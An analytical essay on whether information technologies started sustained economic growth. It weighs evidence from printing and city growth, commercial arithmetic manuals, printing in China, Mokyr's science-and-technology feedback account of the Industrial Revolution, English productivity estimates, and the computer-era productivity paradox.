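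Our World in Data quotes an estimate that western Europeans produced some 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts of the fourteenth century. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, the doubling time of book output fell from 104 years to 43. The 104-year figure is weak, because historians extrapolate from the few surviving manuscripts and apply many corrections. It does show that output was already rising before Gutenberg, so printers entered a growing market. Buringh and Van Zanden (2009) find in *Charting the "Rise of the West"* that universities and lay readers dominated the demand for books in the later Middle Ages.

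Printing also made copies of a book alike. *A Numerical Revolution* (Danna, Iori and Mina, 2022) describes an Italian arithmetic text of about 1465 that survives in 18 handwritten copies, which differ widely because each copyist chose the parts he wanted. A print run gave hundreds of readers the same page, but books were heavy to transport and damp could ruin them. A printer in Strasbourg who wanted to sell a Wittenberg book usually reprinted it instead of shipping copies in, so identical pages travelled less far than the number of printed copies suggests.

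### Cities with and without a press

Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, found that 205 of 1,811 historic European cities had a printing press by 1500. He compared the cities' growth between 1500 and 1600 in several ways, using population because income figures for individual cities do not exist. Population is a reasonable substitute because more people died in towns than were born there, so a town grew only if it attracted migrants.

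| Comparison | How much larger a press made a city by 1600 |
|---|---|
| 135 cities with a press against 319 without | 22% |
| Allowing for size, location, universities and local institutions | 21% |
| 202 cities followed from 1300 to 1800, each compared with its own past | 40% |
| Using distance from Mainz to predict which cities had a press | 78% |

Dittmar's headline figure of 60% appears to be the last estimate in logarithms, before conversion to a percentage. In the fifteenth century, the cities that got presses grew about 7% more than similar cities, but the margin of error is larger than that difference.

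Printers might still have chosen cities that were about to grow. To deal with this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrument, a factor that affects whether a city got a press but has no other connection with its growth. Only a few men in Mainz knew how to cast good type from lead, tin and antimony, and nobody published the method until 1540. Nearly all the early printers were Germans who had learned the trade from Gutenberg's circle, and they were more likely to settle in cities near Mainz.

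A city 2.7 times as far from Mainz as another was 6 percentage points less likely to have a press, and it grew about 3% less in the sixteenth century. If missing presses explain all of that 3%, going from a 0% to a 100% chance of having a press must have an effect about 17 times as large, or roughly 50%. Using unrounded figures and converting from logarithms raises the estimate to 78%.

The method's weakness is that multiplying by 17 also multiplies any bias. If distance from Mainz reduced a city's growth by even 1% for some other reason, the estimate would be about 17 points too high. Evonomics points out that north-western Europe lay near Mainz and so got books on trade early. The region also faced the Atlantic, where trade was expanding. Dittmar controls for ports, rivers, latitude and longitude, which removes some of this problem but perhaps not all.

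His checks are inconclusive. Distance from Mainz should not predict growth before printing, and Dittmar reports no significant relationship for 1400 to 1500. But the estimate for that century is a 5% loss, larger than the 3% loss afterwards, and it is insignificant only because it is so imprecise. An earlier version of his paper found an insignificant effect of the opposite sign. He also replaced Mainz with Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg and found no significant effect. But those estimates range from a near-total loss of population to a ninefold gain, which suggests that distance from these cities barely predicts who had a press. The margin of error on the 78% estimate runs from almost nothing to more than a tripling. An advantage of 20% to 40% is easier to believe.

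Most of that advantage was in ports. Only 16 of the 45 ports that Dittmar followed over time had a press, but those 16 grew to about four times the size expected from the ports without one. Among 157 inland cities, the gain from having a press was about 10%, which he could not distinguish from zero.

Cities that adopted printing early were 21% larger than otherwise similar cities by 1600, 30% larger by 1700 and 35% larger by 1800. Most of the gain came in the first century, which is consistent with a level effect. But presses had spread to many more cities by then, so the pattern also fits the information-first view. The national figures fit that view less well. By 1500 printers had set up in 56 Italian cities, 40 German ones and only 3 in England, where the Industrial Revolution began.

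### Business manuals and rival printers

In his first study, Dittmar treated every press alike. He and Seabold later recorded more than 295,000 publications and identified the manuals that taught merchants arithmetic, bookkeeping and payment methods. Cities that printed more of these manuals grew faster between 1500 and 1600. Dittmar and Seabold found no robust link between growth and other kinds of printing.

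Growing trade could have created the demand for business manuals, so *New media, competition and growth* (Dittmar 2015) examines the deaths of master printers, which changed the supply. About 40% of printing cities had a single firm, and firms elsewhere often agreed not to compete. A master printer's death broke up such arrangements and let in new firms. The paper reports that the dead owner's firm produced less while the city's total output rose. Where printers of business manuals died, more manuals appeared and the city grew faster. Deaths of other printers had little effect on manuals and none on growth.

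The researchers also used a dictionary of notable Germans. Among people in their late teens or early adulthood when printers of manuals in their city died, the deaths changed how many later distinguished themselves in business and the professions. They had no such effect on careers in the church or the nobility.

Printer deaths are better evidence than distance from Mainz, because a city's prospects are unlikely to have caused them. But a city could lose a printer of manuals only if it had one, so the cities with such deaths were probably commercial already. Outside German-speaking lands, the data also include only deaths that the printer's firm survived. The results were slightly stronger in the German cities, where the data include every death.

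### Why the totals show nothing

Dittmar writes that economists find no sign of printing in aggregate productivity or income. He calls this a puzzle and compares it with the delay before computers appeared in the productivity figures. Clark judged the effect of printing on the whole economy "unmeasurably small".

One explanation is that books were a tiny part of the economy. Suppose that Europeans spent 0.1% of their income on them, and that printers became 20 times as productive over two centuries, as one estimate quoted by AI Impacts suggests. Economists weight each sector's gain by its share of spending, so the whole economy would gain about 0.3% over those 200 years. This leaves out any gains from what readers did with the books, which Dittmar wanted to measure.

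But the gains in cities were also small relative to world population. The 135 printing cities had about 3.2 million inhabitants in 1500 and about 4.2 million in 1600. By Dittmar's lower estimates, printing accounted for about 700,000 of the people living there in 1600, and by his highest, about 1.8 million. By Kremer's figures, world population was then growing by about a million a year, so even a large effect on these cities would be too small to see in world totals.

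Some of the extra growth may also have come at the expense of other places. Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of European city growth in the sixteenth century, but he assumes, and offers evidence, that cities with presses did not take people or trade from cities without them. Even if he is right, migrants from the countryside would add nothing to Europe's total population, although they might earn more in town.

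Printing also had harmful effects. Luther's followers used it to spread the Reformation, and the religious wars that followed depopulated cities. During the Thirty Years War (1618–1648), the output of German presses fell by roughly 80%. Between 1500 and 1800, German cities with early presses grew more slowly than other German cities.

Poor data make this harder to check. Wage records reach back to the early 1400s for only eight cities, and all eight had a press by 1500, so there is no city without a press to compare them with. Across countries, Baten and van Zanden (2008), in *Book Production and the Onset of Modern Economic Growth*, find that higher book output went with higher wages. But richer people buy more books, so causation could run in either direction.

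Defenders of the information-first view can also argue that printing took a long time to affect growth, as cheap books slowly prepared Europeans for science and industry. The city data cannot test that, though Europe's slow growth up to 1750 limits what printing could have done alone. Printing's small share of the economy and the one-time nature of its gains adequately explain why its effect is not visible in Europe's overall growth.

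### Hindu-Arabic numerals and commercial arithmetic

If printing affected growth mainly through business manuals, the arithmetic in them may have mattered more than the press. Until the late Middle Ages, Europeans wrote numbers in Roman numerals and calculated with counters on a board, which worked for adding but was clumsy for multiplying, dividing and fractions. Hindu-Arabic numerals, the ten digits in use today, came from India through the Arab world. Their place-value system let merchants calculate and keep records with the same symbols.

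Merchants needed a notation that could express awkward fractions. One sixteenth-century partner received 3 soldi, 5 denari and 17/23 of a denaro from each lira of profit. With 12 denari to the soldo and 20 soldi to the lira, this share was exactly 4/23 of the profit. Roman fractions, which divided a unit into twelfths, could not express it. Merchants faced the same difficulty every day when they converted currencies.

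Italian merchant-bankers also devised double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction as a debit in one account and a credit in another. Total debits must equal total credits, so a mistake in either column shows up. Double-entry bookkeeping changed how large firms worked, as did insurance contracts and bills of exchange, which moved money between cities without moving coins.

Indo-Arabic numerals spread through schools. Leonardo of Pisa, known as Fibonacci, learned them as a young man in what is now Algeria and explained them in a book of 1202. By 1300 Italian cities had "abacus schools", which despite the name taught written calculation to boys of ten to thirteen. Danna (2026), in *The Craft of Indo-Arabic Numerals*, reports that the numerals took nearly three centuries to become established in northern Europe. They spread inland from one community of teachers and merchants to the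 next, much more slowly than sea trade moved.

Danna and colleagues traced the spread of practical arithmetic through 1,054 manuals written in 97 of 815 European cities between the thirteenth and sixteenth centuries. In their simplest comparison, cities with at least one manual grew 15% more over the following century than cities without. When they compared each city with its own past, the gain was 8%, and they could not rule out zero. Matching each city with manuals to a similar city without them gave 11%. An instrumental-variable estimate based on distance, modelled on Dittmar's, gave 107%.

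That last figure is hard to accept. The instrument is a city's distance from the place where its country's first manual appeared, and those places include London, Lisbon, Lyon and Vienna. Cities near such centres could have grown for many reasons. The timing is also a problem. Danna and colleagues describe how Lyon's fairs brought in Italian bankers in the 1460s, after which local merchants set up schools to catch up, so trade there grew first and created the demand for arithmetic. A gain of around 10% is more plausible, though there is some doubt about whether there was any gain at all.

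Universities and monasteries adopted the same numerals for astronomy, so the researchers' best test repeats the analysis with 681 Latin manuscripts of works by or attributed to the ancient astronomer Ptolemy. Cities that produced these manuscripts grew no faster afterwards, so scholars' use of the numerals was apparently not enough to make a city grow. The test cannot show that the commercial manuals caused growth, because a city with thriving trade would buy such manuals and have little need for Ptolemy's works.

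In the tests with matched cities and the instrument, having a press made no difference to growth. This need not contradict Dittmar, because about seven in ten of the manuals that Danna and colleagues collected are printed, so the count of manuals already includes much of what presses did for merchants. The result fits what Dittmar and Seabold found about content, and gives some support to Benzon's claim that the press spread a change in reasoning that had begun without it. A rag trader, a painter and a carpenter all owned or wrote handwritten manuals before printed ones became common.

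Other places had the numerals or a flourishing trade, but not both. Indian mathematicians invented the numerals, but the sociologist Max Weber noted that modern accounting did not develop in India. Bruges was a major European trading city in the fourteenth century, but its first manual of practical mathematics dates from 1569. Florentines ran the city's international finance, so Bruges could rely on their skills before its own merchants learned them.

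### Printing in China

China is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that printing started a new growth regime. Chinese printers were carving whole pages into wooden blocks before the Tang dynasty ended in 907. In the 1040s, under the Song, a craftsman named Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay. Towns, trade and iron production expanded greatly under the Song, but this did not lead to sustained industrial growth.

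One reply is that the invention that mattered was movable type, which most Chinese printers did not use. Their script required thousands of kinds of type, whereas a European printer needed a few hundred, so movable type saved them little and most kept to carved blocks. But block printing also makes copies cheap, because the carver works once and the printer can store the blocks and print a few more copies when a buyer appears. An account based on cheap copying therefore cannot easily dismiss block printing.

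Another reply is that Europe may have printed far more books than China. According to Quillette's *From Incunables to iPhones* (2023), Europe had 1,000 print shops by 1500, and they produced a million books a year. If Chinese printers never reached a similar output, their readers had fewer books to learn from. But the invention of printing cannot explain such a gap, since China had printing too.

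The usual explanations for the difference between Europe and China are markets and politics. In Europe, rival printers worked outside the guilds in hundreds of cities, and a book that one ruler disliked could be published under another. In China, the examinations for government posts rewarded knowledge of the classics, which gave ambitious readers less reason to buy technical works. Little research tests these explanations. Medieval.eu's *Medieval Manuscripts and Printed Books from China and Europe ca. 581–1840* reports that few studies connect printed knowledge with China's long-run economic change.

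In each reply, printing's effect depends on who was buying and selling books. Dittmar's results for ports fit this view, since a press was associated with much more city growth there than inland. If that is right, cheap copying could strengthen an existing commercial society, but it did not start a new growth regime by itself in Song China.

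## The scientific method and the industrial revolution

Song China and Renaissance Europe both had cheap books, but only Europe went on to industrialise. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that Europe's economy grew because, from the seventeenth century, Europeans began to connect two kinds of knowledge that had developed mostly apart, and each kind then helped the other to advance. He won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for this work. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a mathematical model of growth in which better products keep replacing older ones.

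Mokyr distinguishes propositional from prescriptive knowledge. Propositional knowledge explains why something works, as a law of nature does. Prescriptive knowledge is knowing how to make it work, as in a recipe or a technical drawing. A dyer who soaks cloth in alum to make the colour last has prescriptive knowledge. A chemist who understands how alum binds dye to the fibre has propositional knowledge, and can use it to guess which other salts might work.

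Before the Industrial Revolution, inventors mostly knew what worked but not why. According to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), people attempted things that the right theory would have shown to be hopeless, such as perpetual-motion machines, and good inventions led to few further ones. Income per person in Sweden and Britain hardly grew between 1300 and 1700, although those centuries brought the printing press and Newton's laws of motion. Scientists then began to insist on exact measurement, controlled experiments and reproducible results. Over the past 200 years, income per person has grown by about 1.5% a year.

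### Science and technology feeding each other

*The Past and Future of Innovation* (Mokyr 2025) uses the steam engine as an example. Evangelista Torricelli discovered in 1643 that the atmosphere has pressure, and Otto von Guericke then built the first vacuum pump. By 1707 Denis Papin had a model of a steam engine. In the working engines that followed, steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed it, and the atmosphere pushed the piston into the resulting partial vacuum. An inventor who didn't know about atmospheric pressure would have had little reason to build such a machine. Engines then led physicists to ask how much work a given amount of heat can do, and their answers became thermodynamics.

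Much of technology's influence on science comes through instruments. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister made a microscope lens without the colour fringes and blur of earlier ones, which let biologists see bacteria clearly. Better instruments can also help discoveries win acceptance. The Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands, but he could not explain why. The Nobel Prize essay suggests that doctors might have adopted his advice sooner if he had been able to prove that dangerous bacteria existed. Mokyr's twentieth-century example is X-ray crystallography, which contributed to more than 20 Nobel prizes and to the discovery of the structure of DNA. He counts AI among the newest such tools and calls it a "fabulous" research assistant.

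A loop of this kind doesn't always produce lasting growth. Suppose a 10% improvement in techniques lets scientists advance by 5%, and this in turn improves techniques by another 2.5%. Each round is a quarter the size of the last, so the total gain in techniques levels off at about 13%, which is a level effect. If 90% of each gain passed to the other side instead of half, the total would be about 53%. If all of it did, every round would be as large as the last and growth would never stop. Closer contact between scientists and craftsmen could therefore turn a series of one-time gains into sustained growth, even if neither group became any cleverer.

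American research productivity has fallen since the 1930s even though researchers gained computers and lasers in that time, which suggests that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Mokyr acknowledges such evidence, including the steady rise in the cost of developing each new drug. He replies that science builds taller ladders, so that fruit once out of reach becomes easy to pick, and that the tree is still growing. But so far, better tools have not fully offset the increasing difficulty of making new discoveries, and a growing number of researchers has made up the difference.

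### The falling cost of finding what is known

*The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth* (Mokyr, 2005) defines a society's knowledge as everything that at least one of its members knows. Much of it may be useless in practice. For example, a mill owner with a leaking boiler gains nothing from a solution known only to a stranger in another country. Mokyr calls the time, money and effort needed to find such a solution the access cost. In the eighteenth century, scientific societies, journals, encyclopaedias, handbooks and technical drawings reduced this cost. The column *When Knowledge Was Spread Around, So Was Prosperity* reports that he compares the French *Encyclopédie* and the handbooks to search engines.

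Cheaper access to knowledge raises θ in the idea production function, because the same number of inventors waste less time rediscovering things. It also strengthens the loop, since a craftsman can use a scientific result only if he hears of it. In *The Gifts of Athena*, Mokyr argues that better and cheaper access mattered as much to progress as new discoveries.

Much of what people looked up was observation rather than theory. Mokyr stresses that eighteenth-century researchers spent enormous effort counting, classifying and cataloguing things they could not yet explain, such as the heat capacity of materials or the right fertiliser for a type of soil. In the 1750s, John Smeaton experimented with model waterwheels, changing one thing at a time and measuring the result. He found that a wheel with water falling onto it from above does about twice as much work as one that the stream pushes from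 below. He did this without an adequate theory of energy, using the scientific method mainly to check which practice was best.

The belief behind this work was that people could become richer by learning more about nature, which Mokyr calls the Industrial Enlightenment. He traces it to the English philosopher Francis Bacon, who died in 1626. He argues that it could spread in Europe partly because original thinkers could move to wherever they were most welcome, and no single ruler or church controlled the market for ideas. This explanation resembles the usual one for why printing had more effect in Europe than in China, and it is about as hard to test.

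### French towns and the Encyclopédie

The *Encyclopédie*, edited by Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert, described crafts and machines alongside philosophy. *Human Capital and Industrialization* (Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2014) uses more than 7,000 subscriptions to it in 193 French cities to measure how many people in each city were interested in science and technology. Many subscribers were nobles with scientific interests and progressive views, according to VoxEU's *Knowledge elites, enlightenment and industrialisation*.

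Squicciarini and Voigtländer distinguish two ways in which knowledge might help an economy. Ordinary skills such as reading make workers more productive with existing machines, which raises income but not its growth. A knowledge elite can recognise and adopt new machines, which raises growth, but only when technology is changing quickly. In line with this, French cities with more subscribers to the Encyclopédie per inhabitant grew faster once France had begun to industrialise. They also had taller soldiers, higher disposable incomes and more industrial activity. Literate cities were richer, but literacy did not predict growth.

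Squicciarini and Voigtländer also used British patents to identify the industries where technology was advancing fastest, and compared French firms using a survey from the 1840s. Firms in the more innovative industries were more productive in cities with many subscribers to the Encyclopédie. This is better evidence than city growth alone, because a city that was simply rich should have had more productive firms in every industry.

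The subscriptions came before the growth, so the growth cannot have caused them. But a town with ambitious merchants might have bought more encyclopaedias and also built more factories, even if nobody learned anything useful from the books. Rosenberger's doctoral thesis addresses this problem by using differences in supply. Only some cities had booksellers who could buy wholesale from the publishers, which affected sales for reasons that had less to do with local demand. He concludes that sales of the *Encyclopédie* and of a large survey of industrial techniques by the French Academy of Sciences caused cities to grow. However, booksellers also preferred towns with many readers, so his method reduces the problem but may not remove it.

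Both studies compare French cities, and France was not the first country to industrialise. They support the claim that access to knowledge helped places adopt new technology, much of which came from Britain, but provide less evidence about how that technology originated.

### English teachers, instrument makers and books

Oxford and Cambridge had a reputation for ignoring the new science, and their official curriculum hardly changed. Koschnick (2022), in *Spreading the Scientific Revolution in English Universities*, argues that students learned it anyway, from innovative teachers. In a fuller study, *Teacher-directed scientific change*, he collected records of all 111,242 students at the two universities between 1600 and 1720 and used language-processing software to measure the topics of their publications. He found that the teachers students encountered influenced the direction of their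 later research. This helps explain the success of English science, but few of the people who built the first engines and cotton machines had been to either university. Thomas Newcomen, who built the first successful steam engine in 1712, sold ironware.

Kelly and Ó Gráda (2022) argue in *Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions* that historians have drawn too sharp a line between philosophers and craftsmen. A large and varied group of mathematics teachers, textbook writers and instrument makers worked between the two, serving customers from navigators and surveyors to bookkeepers. Their "practical mathematics" spread useful skills, much as the merchants' arithmetic manuals had done. It also left Britain with many instrument and watch makers, who had the experience of fine metalwork that builders of complicated machinery needed. James Watt, for example, was making instruments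 for the University of Glasgow when he repaired a model of Newcomen's engine and saw how much steam it wasted.

Works in Progress' *How mathematics built the modern world* (2023) goes further, arguing that measurement and calculation did more for industry than scientific discovery did. This is close to Benzon's view that arithmetic, rather than the press, changed how people reasoned. The usual doubt about cause and effect applies, because instrument makers owed their success to a trading nation's need to navigate ships and survey land.

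The most direct test of Mokyr's loop is Koschnick (2025), *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* He finds strong evidence that feedback between the two kinds of knowledge became positive in the second half of the eighteenth century and increased patenting. This timing fits Mokyr's account, which requires the link to have formed before growth became self-sustaining. But patents are an imperfect measure of invention, because many inventors kept their methods secret or never applied for protection.

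In *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026) looked for belief in progress in the wording of 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. They found that the language of science began to separate from that of religion in the middle of the eighteenth century. In the same century, books that used industrial language became more oriented towards progress, especially those that combined science with political economy.

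These dates are less certain than the sample size suggests. A 2023 draft by Almelhem and colleagues used 173,031 works and dated the change to the seventeenth century, about a hundred years earlier. The earlier date would put the new attitudes well before industry, while with the later one, early industrial success could have inspired them. Printed books also record what authors wrote and publishers sold, which may differ from what mechanics believed.

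### When English productivity began to grow

English wages and population records provide a separate check on the timing. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used them to estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870. In a country with a fixed amount of land, more workers mean lower wages, and the simplest form of their model is

W = (1 − α) A (Z / L)^α

Here W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is land and L is the number of workers. α determines how steeply wages fall as the number of workers rises. The Black Death killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to productivity, so the rise in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s gives an estimate of α of 0.70. At that value, halving the number of workers raises wages by about 60%. Any change in wages not due to population is then counted as a change in productivity.

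By 1630, after three centuries of plague and recovery, England had almost exactly the same population and wages as in 1300. Productivity could not have grown much in between, or wages would have been higher for the same population. After 1630, wages and population rose together.

How fast productivity grew depends on the version of the model:

| Version of the model | Before 1600, per decade | 1600 to about 1810, per decade | After 1810, per decade |
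|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, and land becomes less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version. Productivity takes about 350 years to double at 2% growth a decade, and about 140 years at 5%. Clark's series shows English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. They attribute part of the disagreement to an error in an earlier version of Clark's data.

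The large gap in the last column comes from steam. Before coal, nearly all energy came from food, fodder and firewood, all of which take land to grow. In England and Wales, coal supplied 84 petajoules in 1700 and 1,689 in 1850, while all other sources together rose only from 85 to 146. The preferred model counts this escape from the limits of land separately from productivity, so the 5% figure leaves out much of what the steam engine did. The higher figures are more relevant to Mokyr's argument, since the steam engine is his own example of science and technology helping each other.

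Bouscasse and colleagues fixed the 1810 date in advance to represent the Industrial Revolution. They did estimate the earlier date, and 1600 was the most likely in every version. But the simplest version gives only a 60% chance that growth had begun before 1640 and a 73% chance that it had begun before 1680.

If growth did begin around 1600, science as Mokyr describes it came too late to start it. Torricelli's discovery came four decades later, and the rapid growth of scientific journals a century and a half later. Printing fits somewhat better, because English literacy rose considerably in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Bouscasse and colleagues list printing as a plausible cause, along with the Reformation, the decline of feudalism and overseas trade. Overseas trade probably helped London grow from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. The faster growth of the nineteenth century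 fits science better, since it came about half a century after Koschnick's date for the start of positive feedback.

The estimates by Bouscasse and colleagues also help explain why Mokyr thinks the real puzzle of the Industrial Revolution is why growth continued after about 1820. English population responded very slowly to income. After a plague, it took between 116 and 354 years to recover half of its loss, depending on whether the model allows for changes in the number of days people worked. A burst of invention could therefore keep people in a Malthusian society unusually well off for centuries before the gains faded. Bouscasse and colleagues think this happened in Song China and the Dutch Republic, and England's prosperity in 1800 could have faded in the same way.

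### Dear labour and cheap coal

The economic historian Robert Allen attributes the same inventions to prices. British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so it paid to invent machines that saved labour and burned fuel. Suppose a spinning machine costs 40 shillings a year to own and run and saves 60 days of work. If a spinner earns a shilling a day, the machine saves 60 shillings and makes a profit of 20. If she earns sixpence, half as much, it saves 30 shillings and loses 10, and nobody will spend years perfecting it. This would explain why France, which had excellent scientists and the *Encyclopédie*, did not develop the cotton and steam technologies first. It also explains why early steam engines, which wasted huge amounts of coal, worked mostly at British coal mines and spread abroad only after engineers had cut their fuel use.

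Mokyr objects that explanations based on prices, coal or trade all rely on technological change without explaining it. Inventors can tell from high wages which machines would be profitable, but without the relevant knowledge, a high-wage society would only have expensive goods. Wages also don't fully measure the cost of labour, because a worker who earns twice as much and produces twice as much costs the same per unit of output.

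Bouscasse and colleagues see Allen's account as applying after growth had begun. It requires productivity to have already risen in the seventeenth century, because that rise made British wages high. Prices may then have determined which technologies inventors developed, and coal freed the economy from its dependence on land. On this reading, Allen, like Mokyr, tries to explain why growth continued and what form it took, and he succeeds, but he leaves open what started it.

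### Secure property and open politics

Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue that the decisive change was political. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown had to share power with Parliament and the courts, so people could invest without fearing that the king would seize their gains. Productivity growth does not show the jump that this would suggest. In the simplest version of the model, productivity grew by 3.2% a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2% from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810.

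A stronger form of the institutional argument starts earlier. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argue that Atlantic trade enriched merchants, who then fought for secure property rights and won them in the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution. Allen had earlier described how English farmers slowly gained legal rights to their land from the Middle Ages onward, which gave them a reason to improve it. Both accounts fit productivity growth that started around 1600. The productivity estimates cannot separate the effects of better institutions from those of better technology, because both raise output from the same land, labour and capital.

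Mokyr includes institutions in his own account. According to the Nobel Prize essay, new machines always hurt someone, and Parliament gave the losers a place to bargain but less power to stop the change. Mokyr doubts that institutions alone could sustain growth, because improving them brings diminishing returns. Once courts enforce contracts reliably, making them slightly more reliable adds little. Gains from trade diminish too. He points to Venice and the Dutch Republic, which owed their wealth largely to commerce and good institutions and had lost much of their lead by 1800. But neither had Britain's coal, so these examples could also support Allen's explanation.

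### Craftsmen who knew little science

The most direct challenge to Mokyr comes from the history of individual inventions. On the blog Roots of Progress, Crawford (2019) examined whether each of the main ones depended on science or on tinkering. Abraham Darby learned to smelt iron with coke in the early 1700s, before chemistry was a science. He knew other industries used coke, and he tried it on iron. James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny by making small mechanical improvements, without drawing on any scientific principle, as Econlib points out. The historian John Harris argues that French reliance on scientists did harm in steelmaking, because the scientists' early advice was misleading and their later advice rather useless.

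Mokyr concedes that seventeenth-century science had little to do with the main inventions of the eighteenth century and that most advances in physics, chemistry and biology came too late to affect them. He also notes that some historians think influence ran mainly from technology to science. But he argues that craftsmen who only copied and refined the best existing methods would eventually have run out of improvements. An ironmaster who doesn't know why coke works can adjust the furnace by trial and error, but when a different ore gives brittle iron, he can't tell what went wrong. Steelmaking improved further in the nineteenth century once people understood that oxygen removes carbon from molten iron.

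The artisan account is strongest if artisans had good access to practical knowledge. Thousands of skilled workers who read handbooks, bought instruments and visited one another's workshops might have kept improving machines for a long time without a theory of heat or matter. Mokyr would count their tables of facts as propositional knowledge, which he deliberately defines more broadly than science. That definition makes his account harder to refute, because almost any organised record of what works supports it.

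### Whether science was necessary

The accounts disagree less about the first inventions than about what would have followed without science.

| Account | What kept growth going | Whether science was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Mokyr | Exchange between science and craft | Not for most early inventions, but necessary for growth to last |
| Allen | Prices that rewarded labour-saving and coal-burning machines | Helpful for the steam engine, but not enough without the right prices |
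| Institutions | Secure property and freedom to compete | One useful result of an open society among others |
| Craftsmen | Skill, practice and trial and error | Unnecessary, at least until well into the nineteenth century |

The industrial revolution began independently only once, so historians cannot compare several cases to see which conditions they shared. Britain in 1780 had high wages, cheap coal, a strong Parliament, skilled craftsmen and a lively scientific culture. Other countries lacked several of these conditions at once. France had the science but more expensive coal and lower wages, while the Dutch Republic had science, trade and good courts but little coal. Countries that industrialised later could buy British machines and hire British mechanics, so their experience shows what it takes to copy an industrial economy rather than start one.

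If several conditions were all necessary, each account can be right about its own condition and still understate the others. Comparing French towns cannot show whether science was one of these conditions, because all the towns had access to the same national science and, eventually, to British technology. Such comparisons measure how much additional knowledge helped, but not how an economy with no science would have developed.

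Later inventions support Mokyr's argument better than those of the 1700s do. The electric generator came from a scientific discovery, not from refining waterwheels or steam engines. Michael Faraday showed in 1831 that moving a magnet near a wire produces a current, and engineers spent the next half-century turning that effect into a power supply. For electricity, at least, science was necessary. An economy without electricity would still have had coal, railways and ever better steam engines, but the English records cannot show how long those could have kept productivity rising at the pace of the early nineteenth century.

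## Computers and the internet: the information technologies that did not speed up growth

Electricity reached its full effect on output about a century after Faraday's experiment, and computers have had about seventy-five years so far. In 1963 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology bought an IBM mainframe for $3.1 million, or about $30 million in 2023 prices. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who used it as a student, estimates that a smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful. If the phone costs $600 and is 200,000 times as powerful, the price of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten billion in sixty years. No earlier information technology improved nearly as fast. If cheaper storage, transmission and calculation were enough to start a new growth regime, one should have started by now.

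### American productivity since 1948

Output per hour of work rises when workers have more equipment or better qualifications, or when TFP grows. Official figures for American businesses give these yearly rates, leaving out the small contribution of qualifications.

| Period | Output per hour | Part due to TFP | Part due to more equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 2.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 1960–73 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
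| 1973–81 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 1981–97 | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1997–2005 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 2005–18 | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow, who had pioneered the measurement of TFP, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox. Companies were buying computers. A 1990s article in The New York Review of Books reports that about 40% of businesses in one sample invested in them in 1977 and more than 80% did so two decades later. According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, computers' share of American investment in equipment rose from almost zero in 1975 to more than 27% in 1996, after adjusting for falling prices.

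One explanation reviewed in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) is that computers were still a small part of the economy, as books had been in the age of printing. If computing makes up 1% of a firm's costs and gets 20% cheaper every year, the firm saves 0.2% of its costs a year, which is hard to see in national figures. This explanation fits 1987 well but fits later decades less well, because by then firms had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on computers.

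The pickup in productivity growth that began in the mid-1990s lasted about ten years, though many observers had thought it was the start of a new era. Output per hour grew 3.2% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3% a year from 2004 to 2015 (Murray 2018, *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?*). Even during the pickup, TFP grew no faster than it had in the 1950s, when hardly any firm owned a computer. Growth of 3.3% instead of 1.7% for eight years leaves output per hour about 13% higher than it would have been. A gain of that size followed by slow growth is the pattern a level effect produces.

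### Growth by constant additions

The slowdown may look mysterious only because economists expect productivity to grow by a steady percentage. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, argue that TFP instead grows by a roughly constant amount each year. (Callum Jones, the first author, is a different economist from Charles Jones.) The two models are

exponential: A(t + τ) = A(t) × e^(gτ)

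additive: A(t + τ) = A(t) + bτ

where A is TFP, τ is the number of years ahead, g is a growth rate and b is a fixed yearly addition. With American TFP set at 1 in 1947, b is about 0.025. That is 2.5% growth at first, 1.25% after forty years, when TFP has doubled, and 1% after sixty. The actual slowdown followed this path closely.

Telling the models apart takes time because their predictions diverge slowly. Starting from 1 and growing at 2%, the exponential model reaches 1.221 after ten years and the additive one 1.200, a gap only about twice as large as a plausible error in the data. Jones and colleagues therefore made repeated ten-year forecasts of American TFP with each model from 1890 on, using only the TFP figures available at each date. They let b and g drift over time so that neither model assumed a fixed trend. They scored each model by how much probability it had assigned to the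 actual outcomes.

The comparison started with 90% confidence in the exponential model. That figure hardly changed until the 1970s, partly because early growth was slow and partly because the trend shifted in the 1930s. Confidence in the additive model then rose to nearly 100%, with a short dip during the computer boom. Its typical forecast error was about a third smaller than the exponential model's. The additive model also did better in all but one of 23 countries, and TFP in Taiwan grew along a nearly straight line during its economic miracle. The result for China was unclear because its growth changed so sharply around 1980.

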